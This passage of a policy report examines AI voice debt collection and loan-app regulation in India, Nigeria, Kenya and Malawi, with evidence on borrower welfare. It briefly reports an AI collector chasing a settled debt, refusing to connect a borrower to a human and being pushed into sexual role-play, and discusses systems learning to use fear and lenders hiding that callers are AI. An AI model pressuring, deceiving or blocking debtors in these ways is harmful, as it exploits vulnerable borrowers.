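Their main explanation is that borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and were less likely to keep them. On the first call that a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a person to obtain a promise to pay, and its conversations were about half a minute shorter. By the end of the day, borrowers who had promised a person were 20 points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the AI. The voice was easy to recognise as artificial, and the researchers suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong. This fits the figures, but borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised the AI may have differed from those who promised a person.

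Part of the human callers' advantage came from calling people other than the borrower. Until April 2022, they were much more likely than AI to call a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues, by the fourth day. The lender then barred both from calling these contacts before the fifth day, and AI's shortfall through day four fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that such calls work, though some of the change may instead be due to AI upgrades in late 2021. Either way, most of the gap remained when neither called the contacts.

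Subtracting human callers' pay narrows the gap further. On small debts, the researchers then found no statistically significant difference between AI and human callers after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by size, AI still did slightly worse after a year. Many app loans are closer in size to the small debts, so a loan-app lender has more reason to automate than the headline result suggests.

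### Whether newer systems do better

The Chinese AI sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. If it couldn't classify a reply, it ended the call. Five upgrades during the study mainly improved its speech recognition and understanding. The clearest gain in collections was 3 points over the first five days, but the people who took over on day six then collected less, so the total was about the same.

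Language models can respond to what a borrower says, so the 2021–22 results are a poor guide to what they can collect. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 models as collectors, with another model playing the debtor. Most agreed to repayment plans that the debtor could afford but gave away too much of the lender's money. GPT-4o recovered 85.5 per cent and o1-mini 71 per cent. Both models are now old. The test also shows more about negotiating style than about repayment, because a simulated debtor has no rent to pay and can't feel embarrassed.

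Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but their success fell by 80 per cent when they began by disclosing that they were AI. If borrowers hold back mainly because they know they are talking to a machine, a more natural voice that passes for human could also close some of the gap, and lenders would have a motive to hide that the caller is AI. But Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that people will come to assume every caller is a machine and cooperate less with all of them.

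### When a call costs almost nothing

A lender that cares only about money should make another call whenever

Δq × D > c,

where Δq is how much the call raises the chance of repayment, D is the debt and c is the cost of the call. Suppose the debt is $15 and a human call costs 30 cents. The call is worth making only if it raises the chance of repayment by more than 2 percentage points. At one cent a call, less than a tenth of a point is enough. (The costs are invented.) The borrower's distress doesn't enter the calculation at all.

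Real savings are smaller for now. Free Press Journal's *Voice AI Gains Momentum In India* (2026) reports a cross-industry survey in which 61 per cent of firms said voice AI had cut costs by more than 20 per cent per interaction. But the Chinese lender already behaved roughly as the formula predicts. A year after the due date, its AI still called borrowers almost twice a day, long after human callers had cut back. Spread over the roughly 80,000 accounts that Zoey works on, Nutun's 1.8 million calls would come to more than 20 per account in a month.

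All this calling may achieve little. Among the Chinese lender's human staff, those who made more calls per borrower didn't reliably collect more on the first day, although shorter gaps between calls helped slightly. When calls were expensive, that would have been a reason to stop. AI calls also seem to have put borrowers off paying later instalments, so a lender that wants repeat customers still has a reason to stop, but an app that expects to change its name within months doesn't.

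Software also lets lenders tailor the pressure to each borrower at little cost. The note about the sick daughter led Manoj to speak kindly, but a harsher lender could use the same note to find where the borrower was most vulnerable. DPDzero says that its system learns continuously from results. A system that learns only from whether people pay will favour whatever makes them pay, including fear, unless the lender rules that out. Working hours and languages also limit harassment less, because a voice agent needs only a change of settings to call people at midnight in Tamil, while a call centre would need Tamil speakers working at night.

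Replacing human callers with automated ones removes a check on abuse, though a weak one. Human staff made the abusive calls described earlier, so their consciences can't have protected many people. Employees such as Nneka and the former agent who filmed for the BBC did more good as witnesses. In an automated call centre, far fewer people hear the calls, and the lender or its supplier controls the recordings.

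### What automation could improve

Software can follow a script far more reliably than a human collector with a daily target. When a borrower shouted at the Chinese system, it said a polite goodbye and ended the call. A system like the one Luo and colleagues built can send only lines from its library, so a lender or regulator could read all of them in advance.

Automated callers still need a decent script. The Chinese AI sometimes warned borrowers that it might inform their emergency contacts. If someone else answered, it asked whether they knew the borrower and, if so, asked them to pass on a message. Its script also had it tell strangers that their number was linked to a "delinquent" borrower. An AI held to such a script would tell other people about a debt more consistently than human collectors would.

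Agents that compose their own sentences are harder to control. Futurism reports that an AI collector pursued a man called Ben over a debt he had already settled. It refused to connect him to a person, so he tested its limits and drew it into a sexual role-play in which his debt was a giantess. After that he finally reached a human, who confirmed that he owed nothing. A less patient borrower might have paid the debt again.

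Full recordings would let an inspector check thousands of calls without relying on the borrower's word, but they could also be exposed. Besides the exposed calls, Zveare found a faulty login on CreditNirvana's main platform that exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed both flaws the day it learned of them, and David found no report that anyone else had used them.

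The firm that supplies collection software may earn commission, even though the software itself does not. The Chinese lender paid outside agencies 28.8 per cent of what they collected on debts three to six months late. A software supplier on similar terms would have much the same reason to press borrowers hard as Nneka had, and it could change the behaviour of every automated caller at once.

### India's new recovery rules

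In August 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued detailed recovery rules for finance companies, which take effect on 1 January 2027, and near-identical rules for commercial banks. Lenders must record recovery calls and keep the recordings for six months. Callers may contact borrowers only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. and must avoid calling during medical emergencies, so the right prompt in Manoj's case may soon be an instruction not to call. Targets and contracts must not encourage harsh methods, and this ban could apply to a software supplier's commission.

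The Reserve Bank of India's rules don't mention AI or automated callers. Most duties about calls apply to an "employee / recovery agent", and they define a recovery agent as "a representative of a recovery agency" who deals with customers. Corporate Professionals' *When the Recovery Call Comes* (2026), a law firm's guide, takes this to mean a person. On that reading, a lender could argue that the limits on calling hours and the duty to record calls don't cover a voice agent. If a voice agent does count, it would need a certificate from the Indian Institute of Banking and Finance, and getting one requires a training course for debt collectors.

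A sensible regulator would probably treat the firm running the software as the recovery agency and hold both the firm and the lender responsible for every call. This approach is harder to apply when a lender runs its own voice agent, because no outside agency is involved.

The Reserve Bank wrote specific rules for another recovery technology, software that locks a borrower's phone. A lender may use it only on a phone that it financed, may begin restrictions only when the loan is 30 days late, and may never block incoming calls or emergency functions. It must lift the restrictions within an hour of payment or pay the borrower ₹250 for each hour of delay. There are no comparable rules for voice agents. The ban on "excessively calling" a borrower, for example, sets no maximum number of calls. That may work when a collector has 70 people to call in a day, but a lender whose software can make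 thousands of calls an hour needs a daily limit on calls to each borrower, counted across all the numbers it calls from.

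## What loan apps do to borrowers' lives and finances

Abusive collection can ruin a borrower's life, but accounts of it don't show how most borrowers fare. Studies in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi compared people who could get a phone loan with similar people who couldn't, and found no measurable harm on average and some signs of benefit. But these studies covered lenders that were willing to share data, and were not designed to measure harassment. Surveys of ordinary borrowers show more strain. In one survey, 77 per cent had at some point been unable to repay a loan, and most had cut back on food to repay.

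### The randomised trial in Nigeria

Björkegren and colleagues ran their trial with the Nigerian lender described earlier. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender picked 46,937 new applicants at random. It approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless they failed a fraud check, and put the other half through its normal process. Comparing low scorers in the two halves shows how credit affects people the lender would usually refuse. The lender also randomly varied the maximum first loan, from ₦1,000 to ₦13,000 (about $3 to $35).

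About three months after people applied, the researchers surveyed them by phone and analysed 1,618 responses. Among low scorers, automatic approval raised the share with any loan by 37 percentage points and average borrowing from the lender by about $30. These people also borrowed less from friends and family. Their subjective well-being, measured by an index combining life satisfaction with a standard depression questionnaire, was 0.28 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

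The margin of error is wide, from 0.07 to 0.49, but the effect is large for such small sums. The researchers cite an average mental health gain of about 0.1 standard deviations from cash transfer programmes, which cost far more per person. Larger first loans made no clear difference, so the benefit may come from having some money at the right moment or from knowing that more is available.

The trial showed no significant change in income, spending, savings or the ability to cope with a financial shock. Björkegren and colleagues say they can rule out large effects on income and spending, but that seems too strong for low scorers, because the estimate for that group is compatible with spending anywhere from about 40 per cent lower to 65 per cent higher.

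Most borrowers seemed content, and 94 per cent said they did not regret taking a loan. On average they put their chance of borrowing again within a month at 62 per cent, but only 42 per cent did. Payday borrowers in the United States, by contrast, tend to underestimate their chance of borrowing again.

The trial may still make the loans look better than they are. At the time of the survey, borrowers had yet to repay 46 per cent of the money, so many had benefited from the loan without having fully repaid it. The final sample was only 3.4 per cent of the people in the trial, and anyone in trouble over a loan had good reason to ignore a text message inviting them to discuss it. This lender was also mild with defaulters, so the results are good evidence about small loans from such a lender over a few months, but little evidence about loans from a harsh one.

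### Phone loans in Kenya and Malawi

Two other studies looked at loans that people request through a phone menu, without an app. A bank funds the loans and a phone company pays them out. Both lenders refused everyone below a fixed credit score, so the studies compared people just above and just below the cutoff. These two groups are nearly identical, so any later difference between them probably comes from access to the loan. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) studied M-Shwari, a Kenyan product launched in 2012. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied Kutchova, a product of the phone company Airtel Malawi.

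| | Nigeria | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,618 | 4,136 | About 4,000 |
| Time between access and survey | About 3 months | 18 months to 2 years | 3 to 9 months |
| Extra borrowing due to access | $30 | About $10 | About $2 |
| Clearest gain | Well-being up 0.28 standard deviations | Share forgoing expenses after a shock down 6.3 points, from 68% | Share satisfied with their finances up 12 points, from 55% |

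The Kenyan result matters because nearly nine in ten households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a lost job or a failed crop. Those with access to M-Shwari were less likely to give up meals, medicine or other spending because of a shock, although there was no clear effect on any single category of spending. The overall estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. M-Shwari added to people's other borrowing instead of replacing it, and had no clear effect on savings or assets.

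M-Shwari's bank would not release full loan histories for the people in the survey, because it feared the researchers could use them to build better credit scores than its own. The researchers found that access made no difference to default on the first loan, but they couldn't track borrowers who repeatedly fell behind.

The gain in satisfaction in Malawi is hard to take at face value. Being just above the line led only about a third of people to borrow. If the whole gain came from them, their satisfaction would have risen by about 35 points, though they had borrowed less than $6 each over nine months. Some people may have felt safer knowing that credit was available, but the result could also be partly chance. A broader index of financial security showed no effect.

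Malawi's repayment records are more worrying. Borrowers repaid 38 per cent of loans on time and 47 per cent in full but late, and never fully repaid the other 15 per cent. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5 per cent every 15 days. The researchers learned only from the lender's records that the actual fee was 12.5 per cent after the due date and another 10 per cent 15 days later. Fewer than half of borrowers knew there was a late fee. In about a fifth of late cases, the borrower had the money in their mobile account when the deadline passed. Airtel then took the payment automatically and added the fee.

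Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that the most profitable customers were those who repaid late and incurred fees. A lender that scores applicants on expected profit could therefore prefer people who struggle a little but eventually repay.

The researchers also tested whether teaching people about the loans would help. They randomly divided about 26,000 newly eligible customers into four groups, one of which received a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the loan's cost and due date. That group learned something but also borrowed slightly more, and the share who ever defaulted rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7 per cent. The lesson repeated the published late fee because the researchers didn't yet know the real one, so this wasn't a test of full disclosure. The result still suggests that people short of cash won't necessarily borrow less when they understand a loan better.

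### Late payment and overlapping loans

Surveys that recruit borrowers directly, rather than through one cooperating lender, show how often borrowers have trouble repaying. *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry* (Putman, Mazer and Blackmon, 2021), from the inquiry mentioned earlier, used a phone survey of 793 digital finance users in September and October 2020, of whom 430 had taken a digital loan. Of these borrowers, 77 per cent had been unable to repay a loan at least once. Most had cut spending on food and other things to repay, and almost half had left another debt unpaid.

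These figures partly reflect the pandemic, since 64 per cent of the people surveyed said their income had fallen. An earlier survey in CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On* found that about half of digital borrowers had been late at least once and about 13 per cent had defaulted. Neither survey separates loan apps from other digital credit. In the 2020 survey, 91 per cent of borrowers had used one of the three bank products on the M-Pesa menu, and only 38 per cent had ever used anything else.

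The inquiry also obtained loan records from January 2019 to March 2020. At one bank, 67 per cent of borrowers had paid a late penalty. At another, only 7 per cent had, but 17 per cent had rolled a loan over, paying a further fee to postpone the due date. Even among supervised banks, the lender's rules make a big difference to how often borrowers pay extra.

As in the Nigerian trial, default rates depend on whether they are measured per loan or per borrower. At the bank with the frequent penalties, about 19 per cent of loans were late and 7 per cent ended in default. (The report calls these shares of borrowers, but they only make sense as shares of loans.) Among its borrowers, 68 per cent had repaid late at some time and 36 per cent had defaulted. A lender can truthfully report that 93 per cent of its loans avoid default even when more than a third of its customers have defaulted.

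A third of borrowers in the phone survey had held several digital loans at once before the pandemic. According to the inquiry's summary, this share rose to 44 per cent after March 2020. The main text instead says that 44 per cent of that third had overlapping loans again, which would be about 15 per cent of all borrowers. The most common reasons for holding several loans were emergencies (52 per cent) and loan limits that were too small (35 per cent). Only 7 per cent had taken a second loan to repay another mobile loan.

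Overlapping loans are therefore a poor measure of distress on their own. Of the first bank's customers who had accounts elsewhere and had quickly borrowed from another lender, 29 per cent had defaulted at some point, a lower share than among its customers as a whole. That may be because people who default soon lose the chance to borrow again. People like Bhumi Sinha, who borrow from one app to pay another, are more worrying, but a survey of 430 borrowers provides little evidence about someone with 60 loans.

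### Listing with credit bureaus

A default can affect a borrower for years if the lender reports it to a credit bureau, a company that records who has repaid their loans. M-Shwari reported borrowers after 120 days without payment. If the default later prevents a borrower from getting a bank loan for a shop or a house, the loss could far exceed the original debt of a few dollars.

In April 2020, the Central Bank of Kenya cleared all negative credit listings below KSh 1,000 (about $10) and barred lenders that weren't banks from the credit bureaus. The bar meant that app lenders could not see what an applicant owed elsewhere, which Putman and colleagues say raises the risk of over-borrowing and default. It also removed a lawful way to put pressure on defaulters, which may have made shaming more attractive to some lenders, though shaming was already common.

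Credit bureaus can also help borrowers if lenders report loans that people repay. Kenya has required banks to do this since 2014, but compliance was patchy. One of the largest lenders, according to CGAP, at first reported only negative information, so repaying its loans did not improve a customer's credit record.

In Malawi, Airtel's staff threatened to report late payers to the credit bureau but told researchers that they had never reported anyone. Counting credit bureau listings would therefore miss borrowers who paid because they feared being listed.

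### App borrowers compared with similar Kenyans

Recent national data are less favourable to apps in particular. *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used Kenya's household finance surveys of 2019, 2021 and 2024, which together cover more than 50,000 people. It compared app borrowers with people who didn't use loan apps but were otherwise similar in the characteristics recorded, and did the same for people with mobile loans from banks.

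App borrowers were 6.5 percentage points less likely to say they could make their money last until their next income, and other ways of matching people gave a gap of up to 9.8 points. They also seemed less likely to save for emergencies, but that result was weak and disappeared under other methods. People with mobile bank loans did somewhat better than similar non-users at planning their finances and finding money in an emergency.

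Kirui and colleagues suggest that high costs, short repayment periods and repeat borrowing leave people with less to live on. That is plausible, but people may also turn to loan apps because they already run out of money before payday, and matching people on income and education doesn't remove that difference. People who had defaulted before were also much more likely to use an app, which fits either explanation. The study is a reason to doubt that results for bank products such as M-Shwari apply to apps, but it can't show that the apps caused the difference.

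### Why the studies and the reports of abuse seem to clash

The trial and the reports of abuse can both be right, because they cover different lenders and measure different things. Abusive lenders are unlikely to open their records to researchers, and no ethics committee should allow a trial that randomly assigns people to borrow from them. The studies therefore cover lenders whose methods are probably milder than average, while journalists and the police hear mostly about the worst lenders.

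The studies are also too small to detect rare harm. Suppose the Nigerian researchers had asked all 634 people in their automatic-approval group about severe harassment and none had reported any. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 210, because when a survey of n people finds no cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 9,500 of the two million Kenyans who used loan apps in 2019 would have been severely harassed.

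Reports of abuse have the opposite weakness, because they don't include the total number of borrowers. At least 60 deaths in India have been linked to collectors, and there were 661 cases in Cyberabad, but nobody can calculate a risk per borrower from either figure without knowing how many people used the apps involved.

Complaint counts are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how many people borrow, how many of them suffer harm and how many of those complain. If 2 per cent of 100,000 borrowers suffer abuse and 5 per cent of the victims complain, a regulator receives 100 complaints. If a new online form raises the share who complain to 20 per cent, it receives 400, although nobody has behaved any worse. (The numbers are invented.)

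Most people probably don't complain. In the Kenyan survey, 82 per cent of respondents had received a suspicious call or message from a stranger, but only 8 per cent reported it to anyone. Victims of debt shaming may be more willing to complain because the harm is worse, or less willing because they are embarrassed about owing money.

A fall in complaints is equally ambiguous. Kenya's data protection commissioner said that complaints about lenders had dropped. Lenders may have been behaving better, or people may have stopped expecting an answer to their complaints. The drop could also be due to fewer borrowers alone, since the share of Kenyan adults with app loans fell from 6.5 per cent in 2019 to 1.8 per cent in 2024, according to Kirui and colleagues.

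### The case for the loans

For many borrowers, the alternative to an expensive loan is no loan. Brailovskaya and colleagues asked borrowers in Malawi what they did when Kutchova ran out of money to lend and turned them away. Nearly half bought less than they had planned or went without. About a quarter borrowed elsewhere, and 15 per cent used savings. The few who went to moneylenders reported interest of about 36 per cent over two months, so even an expensive digital loan could be cheaper.

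Small sums can also matter more than outsiders might expect. In the Nigerian trial, 37 per cent of people had used loans for medical expenses, and the same share had used them for rent on a home or shop. Someone who can buy medicine on the day a child falls ill may gain far more than the $3 the loan costs. The gains in well-being also seemed larger among the unemployed and people with the lowest credit scores, although the sample was too small to confirm this. If that pattern is real, a cautious lender that refuses these applicants turns away the people who would benefit most.

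Borrowers' own judgement also carries some weight in this argument. In both Nigeria and Malawi, around nine in ten borrowers were satisfied or had no regrets, and many borrowed again. An outsider who wants to close the apps for borrowers' sake should have strong evidence that these borrowers are mistaken.

### What an average can hide

Loans can improve borrowers' well-being on average while doing severe harm to a few. If 99 borrowers each gain 0.3 standard deviations of well-being and one loses 5, the average gain is about 0.25. In a trial, this would count as a clear success. But few people would accept that helping 99 people pay the rent on time makes up for one person losing their job, or their life, because of a collector's lies.

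The average also leaves out the relatives and employers whom collectors harass, because the studies surveyed only applicants and account holders. The relatives and employers gain nothing from the loan, so even a small risk of harm to each of them counts against it, however satisfied the borrowers are.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. The evidence that an app benefited borrowers comes from a lender that was mild with defaulters, so it supports giving people access to small loans but not shaming them. The remaining disagreement is over how many loans lenders would stop making if they could no longer threaten anyone. Banning threats would hardly hurt borrowers if lenders stopped making very few loans. If they stopped making many, some people who now benefit would lose their only source of credit, and a regulator would have to weigh that loss against the harm threats do to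 others.

### The data that would settle the balance

To measure harassment properly, researchers would need a random sample of borrowers from all lenders, including unlicensed ones. Phone companies and banks could help build this sample because they handle the payouts and repayments. Interviewers would ask what each borrower paid in total, what they gave up to repay, and whether anyone threatened them or called their contacts. They would need to wait at least until the loans were well overdue, instead of stopping after three months with nearly half the money still outstanding.

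Kenya's national household survey would be too small to measure harm to app borrowers. Only 1.8 per cent of adults have app loans, so the 2024 round of 20,871 people would include about 370 borrowers. The survey would be large enough, however, to measure harm to people who never borrowed. If interviewers asked everyone whether a collector had contacted them about another person's debt, and 1 per cent said yes, that would be about 200 people, enough to estimate the national rate to within about 0.15 percentage points. The margin would be slightly wider after accounting for the survey's design.

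Regulators could make complaint figures more useful by publishing the number per 10,000 active loans for each lender, and by noting when they open a new way to complain. Credit bureaus could report how many people lenders have listed over small digital loans, how large the debts were and how many of those people later failed to get other credit.

Finding out whether threats keep credit available is harder, but a regulator could do it without sending borrowers to an abusive lender. If it plans to enforce a ban on contacting third parties, it could start with a randomly chosen group of lenders and enforce it against the others a few months later. It could compare how many new customers the lenders in each group accepted, what they charged, how many loans went unpaid and how many people reported harassment. Some borrowers would be protected later than others, which is a real drawback. But regulators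 with few inspectors can't reach every lender at once, and choosing the order at random would at least show what the ban achieves.

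## Nigeria's lending rules and the court case that suspended them

Nigeria's national rules for loan apps come from its competition and consumer agency, the FCCPC, rather than its central bank. The FCCPC began registering lenders in 2022 and issued binding regulations in July 2025. Nine months later, a court suspended the regulations at the request of companies that lend phone credit, a product with little connection to the harassment that had prompted the rules. The court upheld the regulations in July 2026, but the companies have appealed.

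### From raids to registration

When Nigerian loan apps needed only a state moneylender's licence, the first well-known penalty came under privacy rules. In August 2021 the National Information Technology Development Agency, which then enforced those rules, fined Soko Lending ₦10 million after it messaged a customer's contacts about a late payment. The contacts had never agreed to the company's use of their data.

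The FCCPC could act against lenders without a new lending law because the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 covers businesses in every sector. In March 2022, the commission and other agencies raided lenders' offices in Lagos. In August, the commission ordered payment companies to stop serving lenders under investigation, according to Condia's *106 digital lenders are now licensed to operate in Nigeria*. Such an order can hurt a lender more than removal from the Play Store, because lenders need payment services to pay out loans and collect repayments.

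The commission introduced an interim registration framework the same month. It registered lenders while a joint task force was still investigating the industry over possible privacy violations, and it gave many of them only conditional approval. Nairametrics' *FCCPC approves 94 companies as digital money lenders* (2023) reported that 49 had full approval in late January 2023. By the 27 March deadline, 173 lenders had registered, 119 of them with full approval, according to Infusion Lawyers, a Nigerian law firm. Prime Business Africa's *FCCPC Takes Down Approved Loan Apps’ List After Probe Discovers Foul Play* (2023) reported in August that the commission had withdrawn its list of approved apps for a "clean-up" after investigating how the apps operated.

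Lenders that broke the interim rules risked having their apps removed from the Play Store. Many kept operating by offering their apps as installation files elsewhere, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC grants full approval to 48 more loan app companies* (2026), and harassment remained rampant.

### What the 2025 regulations require

The Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations (DEON Regulations) took effect on 21 July 2025. They apply to unsecured consumer loans made by digital or other non-traditional means, whether the borrower receives cash, airtime, mobile data or something else of value. They also cover buy-now-pay-later products and the platforms and partners that help lenders operate, according to *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders* (2025), a guide by the law firm Templars. Firms that the central bank already licenses have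 some exemptions.

Lenders need the FCCPC's approval and must state their prices clearly. They may not access borrowers' contact lists, shame borrowers or issue loans nobody asked for. The commission also monitors interest rates, but its summary, *Digital Lending* (2025), calls only for "fair interest rates" and gives no maximum. Neither monitoring nor price disclosure will achieve much unless all lenders calculate their rates the same way.

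Violators face fines of up to ₦100 million or 1 per cent of turnover. On the daily targets Nneka described, a lender with 20 collectors would expect them to recover roughly ₦3 million to ₦4.8 million a day. Soko's fine would equal two or three days of those collections, while ₦100 million would equal 21 to 33 days. Collections aren't profit, so the larger fine could seriously damage a firm of that size.

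Directors also risk disqualification for up to five years. That could deter owners who abandon one app and launch another under a new name, though they might avoid the ban by appointing someone else as director.

Lenders originally had 90 days to register. The FCCPC didn't announce the regulations until 3 September, when nearly half that time had passed, and it later set a deadline of 5 January 2026. Vanguard's *FCCPC begins clampdown on digital money lenders* (2026) reported on 21 January that the commission had removed lenders that missed the deadline from its approved list. Odeyinka's *FCCPC Removes Non-Compliant Loan Apps from Approved Register, Advises Nigerians* reported that those with conditional approval lost it. The commission had also warned that it could tell app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with such lenders.

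### What the official lists show

Borrowers can look up a lender on the FCCPC's lists, which ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria cleans up digital lending space* and WeeTracker's *Nigeria’s 434 Fully Approved Digital Lenders* explain. Nairametrics reported the counts below on 27 June 2026.

| List | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | The lender has met the FCCPC's requirements | 505 companies (disputed) |
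| Conditional approval | The lender may operate while it completes its paperwork | None |
| Waiver | The central bank already licenses the lender | 32 companies |
| Watchlist | The FCCPC suspects unethical practices or unregistered lending | 112 apps |
| Delisted | The app is no longer on the Play Store because of violations | 54 apps |

Nairametrics reported that 48 lenders had moved from conditional to full approval, raising the total from 457 in January to 505. A day later, the FCCPC called the report false and said it had approved no new lenders while the court order was in force, according to Fabunmi (2026), *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria’s licensed loan App list*. Nairametrics had used the commission's own updated list, so the extra names may reflect decisions made before the order. The January figure of 457 is safer to use.

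Even that is more than two and a half times the number registered in March 2023, and many companies run several apps. Nairametrics put the total at over 1,000 apps. Adewale Adeoye, a financial analyst in Lagos, told the site that monitoring so many companies takes a lot of capacity, and that digital lending is only a small part of what the FCCPC oversees. Gbemi Adelekan, the lenders' association president, agreed that the numbers could overwhelm the commission, though he said it had responded quickly to the industry's problems so far. The regulations gave the FCCPC clearer powers and larger penalties, but oversight can still be weak if the commission has too few staff to use them.

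Approval also shows less about a lender's conduct than borrowers might assume. In the audit described earlier, nearly half of the approved Nigerian apps requested data that national rules bar them from accessing. The researchers collected those apps in the month the DEON Regulations took effect, so their results can't show whether the regulations have made a difference.

A commenter on the Nairametrics article claimed that 95 per cent of loan platforms still demanded repayment within six or seven days and began harassing borrowers the day before it was due. The percentage is surely a guess, but if such loans are common, many lenders are either breaking Google's rule against loans due in full within 60 days or reaching borrowers outside its app store.

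### Why phone credit ended up in court

Phone customers in Nigeria who run out of credit can get some in advance and repay it later with a fee. THISDAYLIVE's *Airtime Lending Faces Defining Court Test As Judge Rules on N400bn Market* (2026) cites an industry estimate of ₦400 billion for this market. More than 40 million people use the service, according to court filings by the Wireless Application Service Providers Association of Nigeria (WASPAN), whose members run additional services over phone networks.

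The FCCPC treats an advance of airtime as a consumer loan. WASPAN argued that it is a telecoms service and that only the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) may regulate it. But WASPAN's own filings weaken its case, because they describe companies that assess customers' credit, help to advance the airtime and bear the loss when customers default, much as a lender does. In THISDAYLIVE's *Subscribers Fear Fresh Disruption to Airtime Lending Services* (2026), Seun Sofoluwe, a resident of Abeokuta, said some people rely on the service so heavily that they do "debt-to-debt servicing", repaying one advance to qualify immediately for the next.

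WASPAN's better argument is that rules against debt shaming address a problem airtime loans mostly don't have. An airtime lender can usually take what it is owed when the customer next buys credit, so it has little reason to phone the customer's family.

The regulations also threatened the business of established airtime lenders. At least one provider of airtime and data loans must be locally owned, lenders and their partners must register jointly, and firms need the FCCPC's approval for agreements that would give them a dominant position. These requirements probably help explain why WASPAN fought so hard. THISDAYLIVE's *Court Ruling Casts Doubt over Legal Status of Five Firms* (2026) reports that two days after WASPAN won its first court order, the FCCPC publicly called the association and its members a "desperate cartel".

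Enforcement immediately hurt customers. In April 2026 the phone companies MTN, Airtel, Globacom and 9mobile stopped offering airtime credit to comply, according to Techeconomy. Farouk Rabiu, an employee in Lagos, told THISDAYLIVE that he had run out of data and hoped to borrow some to access his bank account.

### The three-month suspension

WASPAN went to the Federal High Court in Lagos on 14 April 2026 and won interim orders the next day. Justice Ambrose Lewis-Allagoa granted them ex parte, after hearing only WASPAN. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, WASPAN wanted to block 12 paragraphs of the regulations. The judge barred the FCCPC from enforcing the contested provisions, penalising WASPAN's members or interfering with their services. He also barred further directives under the disputed framework.

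The commission was slow to stop. On 22 April it approved five companies to provide airtime credit, according to The Sun Nigeria's *FCCPC expands approved airtime lenders to nine amid ongoing court battle* (2026). It asked the court on 28 April to lift the orders, but the court refused. On 18 May the commission's head faced contempt proceedings, and four days later the FCCPC (2026) announced that it "hereby suspends" the regulations. (The Sun also reported that it had approved four more companies by June, which the commission denied.)

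In July, however, the FCCPC (2026) said it had suspended enforcement "immediately" on receiving the order in April. That is hard to reconcile with the approvals of 22 April or the wording of its May announcement. The orders lasted 96 days, but the commission publicly observed them for only the last 59.

When the commission did stop enforcing the regulations, it stopped for everyone. By WASPAN's own account, reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *WASPAN urges FCCPC to comply with court orders in DEON regulations dispute*, the orders mainly protected its members. The commission may have gone further than it had to, though the ban on new directives was broad and its head was facing a contempt case. The dispute was over phone credit, but the suspension also covered the rules that protected cash borrowers' contact lists.

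The FCCPC could have limited this risk by regulating airtime credit separately. Covering both products in one set of rules gave a well-organised industry a reason to attack protections that loan-app borrowers needed. The timing also favoured WASPAN, because the commission had begun enforcing the regulations only in January and had few results to show a judge, while WASPAN could point to services that had already stopped. The delay benefited lenders that had put off complying, but not those that had complied on time.

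Borrowers kept some legal protection during those months because the orders bound only the FCCPC. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which enforces a separate privacy act passed in 2023, has been running its own investigation of loan apps. The act allows fines on large data users of up to ₦10 million or 2 per cent of yearly revenue, whichever is greater. For a lender with revenue of ₦10 billion, that would be ₦200 million, twice the maximum under the DEON Regulations. Contact harvesting is a privacy matter, so the commission could pursue it whatever happens to the lending rules.

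### Which regulator has the last word

On 20 July 2026 Lewis-Allagoa dismissed WASPAN's suit and lifted the interim orders, and the FCCPC resumed enforcement. The judge had to reconcile two laws. Section 90 of the Nigerian Communications Act of 2003 makes the NCC responsible for competition and consumer protection in telecoms, and WASPAN says this responsibility is exclusive. Section 104 of the FCCPC's act gives the FCCPC precedence on the same subjects across the economy.

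The judge ruled that the FCCPC takes precedence on competition and consumer protection, while the NCC and other specialist regulators keep their licensing and technical roles, according to allAfrica's *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market* (2026). "Concurrency means coexistence, not displacement," he held. He also ruled that the FCCPC cannot issue telecoms licences and that the regulations don't create any.

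WASPAN considers the ruling contradictory. It argues that paragraph 7, which requires a company to get the FCCPC's approval before lending, amounts to a licensing scheme (allAfrica, *Waspan Appeals Judgement Upholding FCCPC's Deon Regulations*, 2026). This fairly describes the practical effect, since a company that sells only airtime credit can't trade without approval. But a company may need separate permissions to lend and to run a telecoms service.

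This distinction also matters for the five companies approved in April. Ilemona Onoja, a lawyer and commentator, told THISDAYLIVE that the judgment raised questions about the legal basis of their approvals. If those approvals only permit lending, the judgment doesn't obviously undermine them, but the companies would still need whatever licence the NCC requires.

Disagreement between the two regulators is a harder problem. The NCC might license a service that the FCCPC then refuses to approve, or the FCCPC might order a service to stop and cut off millions of phone users. Gbenga Adebayo, who chairs the association of telecoms operators, welcomed the judgment but urged both agencies to agree on how to coordinate before they take action that disrupts services.

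WASPAN's notice of appeal, dated 21 July, lists nine grounds. Some concern only telecoms. If the Court of Appeal accepted just those, airtime credit would fall outside the regulations and cash loan apps would stay within them. On another ground, WASPAN argues that section 163 of the FCCPC's act, which gives the commission its power to make regulations, covers only matters the act expressly mentions. A ruling for WASPAN on that ground could also threaten the rules for cash loans, even though no loan-app company brought the case.

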